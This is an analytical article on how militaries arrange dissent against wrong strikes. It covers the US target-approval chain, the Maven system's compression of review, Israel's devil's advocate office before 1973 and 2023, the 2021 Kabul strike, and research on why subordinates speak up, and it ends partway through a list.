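# Institutionalized dissent and devil's advocacy in military targeting decisions

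## How a target is approved and who can object

Institutionalized dissent is disagreement that an organization arranges in advance by giving some members the job of objecting, or a standing right to object. A warning then does not have to depend on one person's courage. In devil's advocacy, the best-known form, a superior assigns someone to argue against the prevailing view, whatever that person believes. In military targeting, the work of choosing what to attack and with which weapon, these arrangements are meant to catch a wrong strike before it happens, because nobody can undo it.

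Targeting mistakes persist despite large staffs and rigorous processes, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Its examples include NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

The effect of an objection depends on the objector's position in the approval chain. The American chain is convenient to follow because the US military publishes much of it. The main text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for operations that combine the services. NATO allies share a doctrine, but the United States reserves the right to follow its own when it takes part in NATO targeting.

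### One target, from nomination to strike

Suppose an analyst studying satellite pictures decides that a warehouse outside a port town holds missiles. Under the manual, the analyst's proposal to strike it, called a target nomination, opens an electronic folder. Other analysts add the building's function, its coordinates and the reasons its loss would hurt the enemy. Any of them may raise a doubt, but the manual gives no individual analyst the power to stop the nomination. A folder that falls short of the command's quality standards, however, does not reach the list of candidate targets.

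The next step is vetting, which not every target goes through. The joint force commander, who commands all the services in the operation, can ask the intelligence agencies whether the building matches its description in the folder. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Security Agency are among those that respond. The manual reserves this step for targets at high risk of mischaracterization or with a possible civilian use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. A warehouse that nobody suspects is therefore not vetted. If a warehouse is vetted and the agencies reply that it looks like a food depot, the commander can still strike it, because their replies "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target", according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

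A board then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that say when forces may open fire). A warehouse that fails validation does not go on the target list, and one that passes may go on a restricted list, with conditions such as a ban on cluster munitions.

Staff must also compare the target lists with the no-strike list, the register of protected places. An instruction by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) puts civilian schools, hospitals and refugee camps in its most sensitive category, and a command must take a site off the list before it can approve a strike there. Commands may add a site before verifying it, so they can easily act on a doubt if someone raises it. The details may have changed since then, as a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a newer version of the instruction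 from July 2024.

The same syllabus describes the five-day course that qualifies analysts to estimate collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians and their property. For the warehouse, they produce an estimate for each weapon under consideration. A high estimate does not forbid the strike, and the manual says that numbers alone must not decide the matter. Analysts have no power to refuse the strike, but their estimate can take the decision away from the local commander. If it exceeds the threshold that each theater command sets, the approval authority, the person entitled to order or refuse the strike, becomes the Secretary of Defense or the President.

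Military lawyers review the choice of target and forces in an advisory role, and under the manual, one should be immediately available at every level of command. Civil affairs staff also advise, and they argue for protecting civilians and protected sites. A coordination board, whose members should be senior enough to speak for their parts of the force, then reviews the prioritized list. Intelligence agencies should get a second chance to state their concerns at this stage, especially if much time has passed since validation. The commander or a delegate then approves the list, approves it with changes, or refuses it.

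When orders go out to the units, mission planners receive the reasoning behind the target as well as its coordinates, and the force checks the identification again during the mission. If it becomes apparent that the warehouse is not a lawful target, the manual requires the attack to be cancelled or suspended. It doesn't assign that duty to anyone in particular, so a pilot, a sensor operator and a commander could each wait for one of the others to act.

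### Planned and fleeting targets

The warehouse is a planned target. Planners know about it and can schedule the strike because it will still be there on Thursday. The doctrinal name for this kind of work is deliberate targeting. For air strikes it runs on a 72-hour cycle, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco break down: about 24 hours for developing and nominating targets, 30 for matching them with weapons and aircraft (the stages overlap), and six for writing the orders. Even when everything works, three or four days pass between the higher command's guidance and the strike. The target's folder may be far older, because commands keep target databases for wars they may never fight.

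An objector therefore has days or weeks to raise a concern. The target can change in that time without the folder being updated, so a building that held missiles at validation may hold something else by the time the aircraft arrives.

Dynamic targeting is used for targets that appear, or come within reach, too late to be included in the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. A missile launcher that leaves its shelter, for example, may be gone in minutes. The force works through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The rules still require someone to validate the target, check it against the no-strike list and estimate the collateral damage. But according to the manual, a fleeting target may get a less detailed description than a planned one, and a single aircraft with sensors and weapons may carry out every step from finding to striking, with "a much abbreviated coordination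 and approval process". The manual sets no minimum time for review. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the services' joint manual on the subject, has restricted distribution, so outsiders cannot check whether it sets one.

When a target is fleeting, the only people who can object are those in the strike cell, the small team of operators, analysts, lawyers and a commander that runs the strike as it happens. To deal with haste, the manual recommends deciding as much as possible beforehand and delegating authority to whoever has the clearest view of the situation. The best time to contest such a strike may therefore be days earlier, when the commander decides which targets justify a higher risk to civilians.

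Deliberate and dynamic targeting can overlap. Some targets go through deliberate planning without a set time of attack, and the force then strikes them through dynamic targeting when they appear.

### Where Maven enters the chain

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends or ranks targets for people to decide on. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, which grew out of a Pentagon program founded in 2017. An analyst quoted in Al-Monitor (2026) calls it "essentially an overlay" that fuses sensor data, satellite imagery and intelligence on troops.

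*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how an operator uses Maven. Image-recognition models mark a possible target in a video feed with a yellow box. On one screen, the operator selects it, compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the result. Language models let users query the data in plain English and ask for possible courses of action. Defense One (2026) lists Maven's core functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage, so in the terms of the older process, it is used from nomination through to the end.

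Analysts validate the labels that the models attach, and a human approves the strike, but many of the steps that used to follow approval are gone. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Maven automatically passes the target data and fire orders to artillery units once a person approves. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with the company, that the software can link sensor to weapon as soon as an operator approves the target.

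Before Maven, staff did this work across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Each transfer took time, but it also put the target in front of another person who might have questioned it. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has used about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that needed some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, which leaves far fewer people in a position to notice a mistake.

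On the other hand, twenty people who can see civilian locations, drone video and radar on one map may catch errors that 2,000 people with printouts would miss. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent thinking about it. CSIS holds that the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigor. That may be true, but the figures it published measure speed and staffing, not how many targets were wrongly nominated.

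CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* cites Stanley's sworn statement that the military used AI to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Each target could have received more than three minutes of thought, because many teams work in parallel and planners may have built some of the target folders long before the war. But at that rate, an objection that needs an hour of a senior commander's attention competes with about 20 other strikes.

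A less visible problem is that Maven and the no-strike lists may rely on the same data. Maven's sources include DIA's military databases. Under the 2015 instruction, commands also built their no-strike lists from a military intelligence database, and DIA verified the entries. If both rely on the same outdated record, checking a target against the no-strike list won't catch the error. Old data figured in the 2026 strike on a school at Minab, where, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, intelligence maps did not show that a former military building had been converted to civilian use.

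### Kinds of objection

Dissent means telling those responsible for a judgment or decision that one disagrees with it, whether or not the objection binds them. It ranges from a mild expression of doubt in a strike cell to a government closing its airspace.

Objections to a strike differ in whether they are assigned or spontaneous, whether they advise or bind, whether they come before or after the strike, and whether they stay inside the chain of command. A devil's advocate argues on instruction, while authentic dissent requires someone who holds the opposing view, and there may be no such person. Even a binding objection may not stop a strike. If one crew member refuses to fly, that crew is removed, but another may carry out the strike. Dean Korsak, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, objected after the fact when he pressed his superiors to investigate a deadly American airstrike in Syria in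 2019. An objection of that kind can correct the record and perhaps the next strike, but it cannot help the people already hit. An objector who stays inside the chain of command may have to persuade the officer whose decision is in question.

| Form | Assigned or spontaneous | Advises or binds | Before or after | Inside the chain of command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | Assigned | Advises | Before | Yes |
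| Challenge: a spoken objection during the task to whoever performs or leads it | Spontaneous, though rules may require it | Advises | Before, sometimes by seconds | Yes |
| Halt authority: the right to stop an activity at once without first persuading a superior | A standing right, used spontaneously | Binds | Before | Yes |
| Legal advice | Assigned | Advises | Mostly before | Yes |
| Red card: a coalition member's right to bar its own forces from a strike | Assigned to a national representative | Binds that nation's forces, sometimes its bases or airspace | Before | No, it rests on national authority |
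| Refusal: declining to take part | Spontaneous | Binds only the person refusing | Before | Either |
| Protected channel: a formal route that guarantees an answer and shields the objector from reprisal | Spontaneous use of a standing route | Advises | Either | Often goes around the immediate superior |

An override, a person's decision not to follow a system's recommendation, does not fit the table well because an operator who discards a target nomination on their own authority does not need to persuade anyone. If the operator only reports a doubt to a superior, that is ordinary dissent about a machine's output.

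### Five conditions for stopping a wrong strike

An objection can stop a wrong strike only if someone notices the error and speaks up, the objection reaches whoever has the authority to stop the strike while there is still time, and that person heeds it. If any of these steps fails, the strike can go ahead.

Put invented numbers on it. Say that each condition holds 80 percent of the time, which sounds like a healthy organization, and that the conditions are independent of one another. The chance that all five hold is then

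0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A force in which the right thing usually happens at each step still stops only about 33 percent of wrong strikes.

Perfecting one condition helps only modestly. If everyone who notices an error speaks up, the share of wrong strikes stopped rises only to 41 percent. Stopping nine in ten would require about 98 percent on each of the five conditions. One weak condition also sharply lowers the total. If a fleeting target cuts the chance of objecting in time to 20 percent, the share stopped falls to 8 percent. Halt authority looks attractive because a person who can stop the strike does not need to reach a superior or persuade one. That removes two conditions, and the remaining three, at 80 percent each, give 51 percent.

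Independence is the weakest assumption. An officer who expects the commander to ignore a warning is less likely to give one, so the chance of speaking depends on the chance of being heeded. Reviewers' chances of stopping a strike may also depend on one another. Three reviewers who each had a separate 33 percent chance would together stop about 70 percent of strikes. If all three read the same folder, and so either all notice the error or all miss it, the figure falls to 64 percent, and adding more readers cannot raise it above 80 percent.

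The sum also includes only wrong strikes. Objections will delay or stop some lawful strikes too, and a commander needs estimates of both to decide how much power to give objectors.

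## Devil's advocacy as an assigned job

Israel's Directorate of Military Intelligence has had a devil's advocate office for about fifty years. The office reviews predictions about enemy actions and has no role in approving strikes. But it is the longest-running example of assigned dissent that any military has publicly described in detail, and most of its limits would also apply to a devil's advocate in a strike cell.

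The title "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church. Marchio (2023) recounts in *Analytical Tradecraft* that Pope Sixtus V created the post in the late sixteenth century. Its holder argued against candidates for sainthood.

### The failure of 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed. Israeli Military Intelligence had plenty of information beforehand. Both armies had deployed along the borders, the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria, and a prized Mossad source had given a warning the night before.

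Analysts interpreted all of this using a theory that Israelis later called "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. Egypt did not have those weapons, so the analysts considered war improbable. The theory was based on good sources and had apparently been right several times. But the analysts missed that in 1972 President Sadat had decided on a smaller war that he could fight with the weapons he already had.

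The cabinet appointed a commission of inquiry, chaired by Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, on 18 November 1973. Its mandate, set out in the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *Agranat Committee*, included the intelligence available before the war and how military and civilian units had analysed it. The first interim report followed on 1 April 1974, according to the archive's *The "Agranat Commission" Report*, and Prime Minister Golda Meir's government resigned that month.

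The commission wanted the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the army's regional commands to write their own assessments, so that Military Intelligence would no longer have a monopoly. It also wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser and Military Intelligence to have a permanent mechanism for challenging its own conclusions, which became the control department.

The post of adviser never became established. According to Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, the agencies threatened to isolate anyone who got the job, and prime ministers did not want a go-between. Roll, in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, finds the same pattern in later reviews, whose recommendations Israel adopted only in part. The rival research units were created, but Military Intelligence remained responsible for the national assessment. The control department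 therefore had to challenge a still-dominant organization from within.

A lack of dissent may not have caused the disaster. Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, argues that the commission spared the politicians at the expense of the generals. Meir and her defense minister, Moshe Dayan, thought that the army could easily repel an invasion and that, with an election three weeks away, acting on the warnings would do more harm than waiting. If Oren is right, a second opinion that rated war as likely might have changed little, because the decision-makers weren't worried about the consequences of being wrong. The commission's reforms dealt with estimates of the likelihood of war rather than its consequences.

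### What the control department writes, and who reads it

The department's Hebrew name means "control" or "supervision". Israelis usually call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

Kuperwasser gives the fullest official description of the office in English. The office regularly criticizes the analysis divisions' papers and writes opinion papers against their conclusions. To explore other assumptions, it also writes about sudden changes for the worse that the defense establishment considers unlikely. Its memos go directly to the office of the head of Military Intelligence and to all major decision-makers, so the head of research cannot hold back a paper that embarrasses his division. The staff are experienced officers with a reputation for unconventional thinking, and the analysts respect them.

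Its authority rests on this access. Kuperwasser says that readers give its conclusions "strong consideration", but he mentions no duty to reply to a memo or act on it. He is also not a neutral witness, because he headed the research division, which the watchdog monitored, for five years until June 2006.

Any analyst can also write a "different opinion" memo disputing the conclusions of their own department. Senior officers do not criticize those who do, according to Kuperwasser, and the directorate's slogan is "Freedom of opinion, discipline in action". Yet analysts seldom write one. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessment may already include their views, but the memo's rarity is equally consistent with analysts not believing that they can dissent without criticism.

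Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023), who had access to the directorate's internal documents, published a history of the department titled *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"). They admit that many people doubt the department's value, including heads of the research bodies it criticizes. In its defense, they argue that people protect their egos and cannot be relied on to find their own blind spots, and that a culture of control requires an institution of control.

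The department's influence has varied with its patrons. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the book from the Israeli security institute INSS, reports the book's finding that the department works better the more the head of Military Intelligence trusts its chief. One head of Military Intelligence, Tamir Hayman, turned the department into a civilian body. This dependence is awkward because the department is supposed to be most useful when the head of Military Intelligence is confident but wrong, which may be when he has the least patience for it.

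Its staff also have to stay on good terms with the people they criticize. If they attack too hard, analysts stop talking to them, and the staff write worse papers because they no longer know what the analysts have said and done. The authors recommend a middle way between confrontation and dialogue, which keeps information flowing but also gives the critic a reason to be polite.

### The "tenth man"

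Many people know the office through a story from a zombie film, in which a Mossad agent explains to Brad Pitt's character why Israel was ready for the outbreak. He says that ten advisers on Israel's national security council analyse the big questions, and if nine dismiss a danger, the tenth must argue that it is real, however far-fetched it looks.

Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza retell the scene as an example of the idea's popularity, but the department they describe works differently. It is a permanent office with its own staff, and it chooses its subjects rather than waiting for nine people to agree. The largest difference is that the department's dissent reaches decision-makers as a memo, whereas in the film Israel prepares for the tenth man's scenario.

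### Its record before 2023

No public record shows how often the department's papers were right. The nearest thing is a chapter in the 2023 history in which four officials who headed the department or held senior posts in it each look back on a case from their own service. The cases are the withdrawal from Lebanon in May 2000, Hezbollah's surprise use of a cruise missile in 2006, the discovery of Syria's nuclear reactor, and the Arab Spring.

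The assessments of the withdrawal are hard to judge because they had to account for Israel's own choice, and nobody can know what would have happened if Israeli troops had stayed in southern Lebanon. A critic who predicted trouble after a withdrawal could point to later violence, while a defender of the decision could reply that staying would have been bloodier. The critics' own recollections cannot settle this.

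An Israeli naval vessel was sailing off Lebanon with its anti-missile system switched off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had surface-to-sea missiles. A missile hit the ship and killed four people. The devil's advocate had argued that Hezbollah did have such missiles, citing reports that it possessed Iranian ones, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*. The article presents this as a case in which the contrary opinion had an impact. That is an odd example, because the critic was right about a specific, checkable fact and the ship still sailed with its defenses off.

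One correct paper is also weak evidence unless we know how many others were wrong. An office whose job is to argue the opposite will sometimes be right by chance, and people remember those occasions. The history avoids this problem by not judging the department on accuracy at all. According to INSS, it considers the department successful if analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence and so state their assumptions more clearly. That is a reasonable test for an office meant to improve thinking, but it is too easy for one meant to prevent disasters, because the office could pass it and the disaster could still happen.

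### Two warnings in September 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and seized 251 hostages. The control department had warned of a confrontation.

The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarized a letter of 3 December 2023, obtained by Channel 12, in which the unit's head described his warnings. He wrote papers on 21 and 26 September disputing the widespread view that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet. Both went to decision-makers in the army and the government. He made the same case at an annual assessment session on 26 September and at a weekly discussion before the head of Military Intelligence the next day, ten days before the attack.

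So the procedure worked, in that the critic spoke and the papers reached the top of the system in time for somebody to reinforce the border. But the person with authority did not heed the objection, so it failed the last condition for being useful.

This account comes from the officer himself, who wrote it after the attack, when he had strong reason to show that he had done his job. His warning was also broad. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority was recovering. In the passages that Channel 12 quoted, he did not predict a mass invasion or name a date, so a commander who believed him might still have prepared for rocket fire instead.

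The more precise warning came from a noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, who had not been assigned to dissent. The officer, whom the press calls "Vav" or "V.", had studied Hamas's exercises. On 19 September, two days before the first control paper, her unit issued a dossier on Hamas training for a large-scale invasion. It described drills for raiding Israeli towns and military posts, and rules for holding hostages. Intelligence officials had obtained the underlying plan, which Israel called Jericho Wall, more than a year earlier.

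When the dossier brought no response, she wrote to several officers. In her email, which Fabian quotes in *Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror named as Gaza Division intel officer*, she argued that Hamas had forces that had practised the plan and could carry it out on order. She also acknowledged that Israel might be unable to prevent the attack, and asked for plans to reduce the damage. An officer could have granted this request while still thinking that the attack would probably never come. Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the intelligence officer of the division responsible for Gaza, replied that the scenario was "completely imaginary".

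Amidror disputes that he brushed her aside. In court papers described in Israel National News's *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed*, he says he had ordered the search for the exercises and called a discussion to challenge the assumptions about a Hamas raid. But he did not invite her, and he acknowledges that the discussion was to take place only after the autumn holidays. He also argues that warning of war was not the division's responsibility. The military told the court that warning was part of his job and that he was personally responsible for the errors it found.

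The two warnings would have been stronger together. The control department had access to the head of Military Intelligence and made a general argument about Hamas's motives. V. had detailed evidence of a rehearsed plan but lacked comparable access. Neither account mentions any contact between V. and the department.

In October 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave V. a certificate of appreciation and praised her "intellectual courage", JNS reported in *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). The military has also re-established the control department in an expanded form to challenge assessments systematically, according to Arutz Sheva's *מהמודיעין ועד הגנת היישובים*. The army told Ynet for *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure* that minority assessments now get more prominence. These measures increase dissent, but the 2023 warnings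 had already reached their readers, so it is unclear how far more dissent addresses what went wrong that September.

### Experiments on assigned and authentic dissent

Laboratory research on devil's advocacy began with business decisions. In the usual design, participants receive a company's problem and an expert's recommended plan. Some get only the plan, while others also get a critique of its assumptions. A rival technique, dialectical inquiry, adds a second plan built on the opposite assumptions. Charles Schwenk's meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), pooled the results of such experiments and found that participants who received the critique made better decisions than those who had only the expert's advice.

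In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested whether a person assigned to dissent does as much good as one who means it. They compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who agreed with the assigned argument, and one who disagreed with it. The authentic dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three, so assigned dissent was less effective even when the advocate believed the argument.

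A third experiment is closer to an intelligence officer's problem, because it measured which information people looked for. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to seek information that supports the choice they already favor. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did.

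These findings are consistent because they rest on different comparisons. Schwenk found that an appointed critic is better than no critic, while the other two experiments found that a real opponent is better than an appointed one. A commander should therefore make sure that any real opponent on the staff is in the room, which did not happen with V, and appoint an advocate if there is no such opponent.

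Participants in the three experiments had no superior who could end their careers, and they did not have to decide in minutes whether people would die. Both pressures could change the result, and the threat to careers probably works in the assigned critic's favor.

### Discounting the critic, and protecting the speaker

The usual objection to assigning a critic is that listeners discount what he says because criticizing is his job. Some of this discounting is rational, though it can look like mere closed-mindedness.

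Take an invented example. Suppose a general thinks there is a 2 percent chance of an attack this month. The devil's advocate writes a warning, as he would in nine months out of ten whether or not an attack was coming. The existence of the warning then tells the general nothing, and the chance remains 2 percent. Now suppose that a signals analyst, who is under no orders to disagree, writes one too. She would do so in half of the months before an attack and in only 2 percent of quiet months. Her warning is 25 times as likely if an attack is coming, and the general should revise the chance to

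(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.34.

The general has learned a good deal from her decision to write. He can learn from the advocate only by reading the argument and checking its evidence. That takes time, and a busy reader will be tempted to skip it. The advocate can help himself by citing facts that the reader can verify, as in the missile case. He can also stay silent when he has found nothing wrong, since readers learn to ignore an office that attacks every assessment.

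The reply to the charge is that the role protects the speaker. An ordinary officer who says the whole directorate is wrong risks their reputation, but a devil's advocate who says so is doing an assigned job. The head of the control department could make the same unpopular case four times in a week, twice on paper and twice in front of his superiors. This protection matters most in an organization that punishes spontaneous dissent, and there is testimony that the directorate did. A lieutenant colonel who led the strategic analysis of Hezbollah in 2023 writes in JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7* that colleagues often dismissed challengers as unprofessional or inexperienced. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) also lists the treatment of dissenters among the causes of the failure.

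Assigning a devil's advocate makes it more likely that somebody will object, but less likely that listeners will be swayed just because somebody did. Whether the role is worth assigning depends on how afraid the staff are to speak up. If nobody would otherwise say anything, even a discounted warning is a clear gain. But if an officer is already convinced that something is wrong, having an official skeptic raise the objection instead may remove its most persuasive feature, the officer's own conviction.

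The same lieutenant colonel says that Israel's Lebanon desks had a network of analysts and collection specialists who challenged one another's assessments, while a small group handled Gaza. Colleagues can challenge one another this way without an appointed critic, but only if there are enough people who know the subject.

### Why it seldom reaches a single target

The control department's mandate covers the products and working methods of intelligence research. According to INSS, some Israeli commanders wanted it to examine their own side's plans as well, but its work narrowed back to its original purpose. A paper from the department might dispute that Hamas is deterred, but it would not ordinarily dispute that a particular house belongs to a Hamas commander.

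The department also looks for a different kind of error. It exists because Israel missed an attack, and it writes worst-case papers on whether an enemy is more dangerous than he seems. A devil's advocate in targeting would usually have to argue that a target is less dangerous than it seems, for example that the suspicious man is an electrician or that the barracks is now a school. Officers trained to imagine hidden threats may find this unnatural, and also unwelcome, since a real attacker they let go could kill people.

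Challenging every target would also take a large staff. If a challenger needed two hours to read a target folder, look for contrary evidence and write an objection, the 2,000 targets reported for the first 96 hours of the Iran war would take 4,000 hours of work. Someone on twelve-hour shifts can work 48 hours in that period, so the force would need about 83 challengers, roughly four times the 20 people that one Army corps has used to run its entire targeting cell. About eight people could examine one target in ten, but someone would have to choose which ones, and would be least likely to pick those where nobody had noticed a problem.

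The control department already has this difficulty with assessments. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza warn that the flood of data widens the gap between a small reviewing office and the enterprise it reviews, while trust in automation grows. Claver, in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*, similarly writes that the role's long-term value depends on acquiring the technical literacy to review complex, data-driven systems. A reviewer who cannot tell why software nominated a building cannot judge the nomination itself, only whether the summary reads well.

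Time is shorter still for targets that may move. The control department's head needed days to develop and present his case. A strike cell may have only minutes, and armies are trying to shorten that further. Israel's Military Intelligence is fielding tools that significantly reduce the time between identifying a target and directing fire, Ynet reports in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield*. The same directorate is building more doubt into its assessments while reducing the time its targeting takes. A critic can still raise doubts earlier, when commanders set the terms for such strikes, but one who works only at that stage will never see the mistakes made in individual strikes.

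Secrecy is the remaining obstacle. A critic can test a claim only with access to the evidence behind it, and very few people can see the most sensitive intelligence. Even heads of Military Intelligence have lacked such access. Eli Zeira, who held the post in 1973, complained that his political superiors had hidden secret diplomatic contacts with Sadat from him, as Oren (2022) relates in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*. His successor, Shlomo Gazit, was not among those told when Dayan met Sadat's emissary in 1977. A challenger in a strike cell would rank far below either man. If the case for a strike rests on one protected informant, the challenger may have to take the informant's reliability on trust.

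### The Kabul strike of August 2021

The main American attempt to use a devil's advocate in decisions about individual strikes came after a killing in Kabul. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation from Afghanistan, a US drone fired on a white Toyota in the courtyard of a family home. The strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

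Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. The strike cell followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and interpreted his stops and the containers he loaded, which held water, as preparations for a bombing. The Pentagon at first defended the strike but acknowledged on 17 September that it had been a mistake.

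Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, reviewed the case and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias (the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes), and breakdowns in communication. Video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said considered the child easy to miss in real time. He recommended, among other measures, countering confirmation bias with a "red team" inside the strike cell, meaning someone whose job is to question the conclusion the others are reaching.

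Eight hours is a long time for dynamic targeting, so haste alone does not explain why nobody overturned the interpretation. A challenger could have asked what the crew would expect to see if the driver were an aid worker. An aid worker would make several stops, meet colleagues, carry containers and drive home. The crew saw all of this, and it fitted an innocent man at least as well as a bomber. By asking, the challenger might have shown the cell that hours of watching had added much less to the case than they seemed to, though the question would not have revealed who Ahmadi was.

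But the challenger would have had the same video and the same report of a white Corolla as everyone else. He would also have been arguing against people who feared a second massacre at the airport, and he could only have advised against the launch, not stopped it. Said's remedy addressed the shortage of doubt in the cell but left open how strong the case against a strike would have to be for a commander to call it off.

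Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendations for improvements in December 2021, and nobody was punished. In August 2022 the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which treated target misidentification and cognitive bias as force-wide problems. The plan made the idea from one general's review departmental policy, but later cuts to civilian-harm staff removed many of the people who were supposed to carry it out. The Pentagon has not published how many strike cells have a designated challenger, or any case in which a challenger stopped a strike.

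## Why subordinates speak up or stay silent

The red team that General Said proposed after the Kabul strike would give one person in the strike cell the job of raising doubts. The sensor operator and the analysts have other jobs, but one of them may be the first to see a child on the screen. Researchers who study voice and silence at work, mostly in companies, hospitals and airliners, try to explain why people in that position so often keep their doubts to themselves.

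### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is team members' shared belief that the team will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. The standard account, Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), also covers other social risks, such as asking for help and admitting a mistake.

Psychological safety is broader than trust between two people. A sensor operator may trust his pilot completely and still dread telling her, with a dozen people listening, that she is targeting the wrong house. A close-knit team may have little psychological safety, because people who value their unity can become less willing to disagree. Psychological safety also differs from courage, which means speaking up despite expecting to suffer for it, so a unit that relies on courage will hear mainly from its bravest members.

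Psychological safety can coexist with high standards, though critics sometimes mistake it for low ones. In an earlier study of hospital teams, a nurse told Edmondson that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, so "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another team in the same hospital said that people who made mistakes got "put on trial".

For the 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer, and managers who received each team's work rated the team. Members of psychologically safer teams reported more "learning behavior", such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and trying new methods, with a correlation of 0.80 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The managers also tended to rate the safer teams' performance higher, though this correlation was weaker, at 0.47.

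Differences between teams accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in members' answers on psychological safety, compared with 3 percent for their motivation at work. Teams in the same company can therefore have quite different climates. Members felt safer where the leader coached them and the team had the resources it needed. If strike cells are similar, a policy from headquarters will matter less than the officer in charge of each cell. But these teams built chairs, and the findings may not apply to telling a superior that he is about to kill the wrong person.

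### Is it safe, and will it help?

A junior with a doubt has to judge whether speaking is safe and whether it will do any good. Edmondson makes a similar distinction between the belief that the team won't reject the speaker and the belief that it can use the information. As a rough formula, the junior speaks if

q × h × V > c,

where q is the chance that the doubt is correct, h the chance that the listener acts on it, V the value the junior places on preventing the error, and c the personal cost of speaking. Psychological safety lowers c. Legal protection against reprisal can lower it too, but no law protects a sergeant from looking foolish.

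The evidence on confidence in the team's abilities is less consistent. When Edmondson's team members rated their own learning behavior, this confidence added nothing once she had accounted for psychological safety, but it still made a difference when outside managers did the rating. Burris et al. (2022) argue from two field studies that the benefits of speaking up depend on whether the listener has the means to act. In a strike cell, an analyst may feel safe raising a concern with the analyst at the next desk, but neither can stop the strike.

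A flight attendant who survived the 1989 crash of an Air Ontario jet at Dryden, Canada, described what can discourage a subordinate from speaking up. The aircraft had taken off with snow and ice on its wings. Cabin crews had essentially been trained not to question the pilots, and she expected certain captains not to take an attendant's operational concerns seriously, according to AeroSafety World (2012). Her training also had not covered how ice affects lift, which made it harder for her to know whether her doubt was correct.

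People seldom make such a calculation, especially in a few seconds. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) found that people rely on taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They first interviewed employees at a large corporation, who held back even suggestions that would have helped the company. In three further studies, they used surveys and found that such beliefs were widespread and helped explain silence even after accounting for other factors.

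A blog summary of the research, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five of these beliefs. In plain words, they are:

- The boss will take criticism of the work personally.
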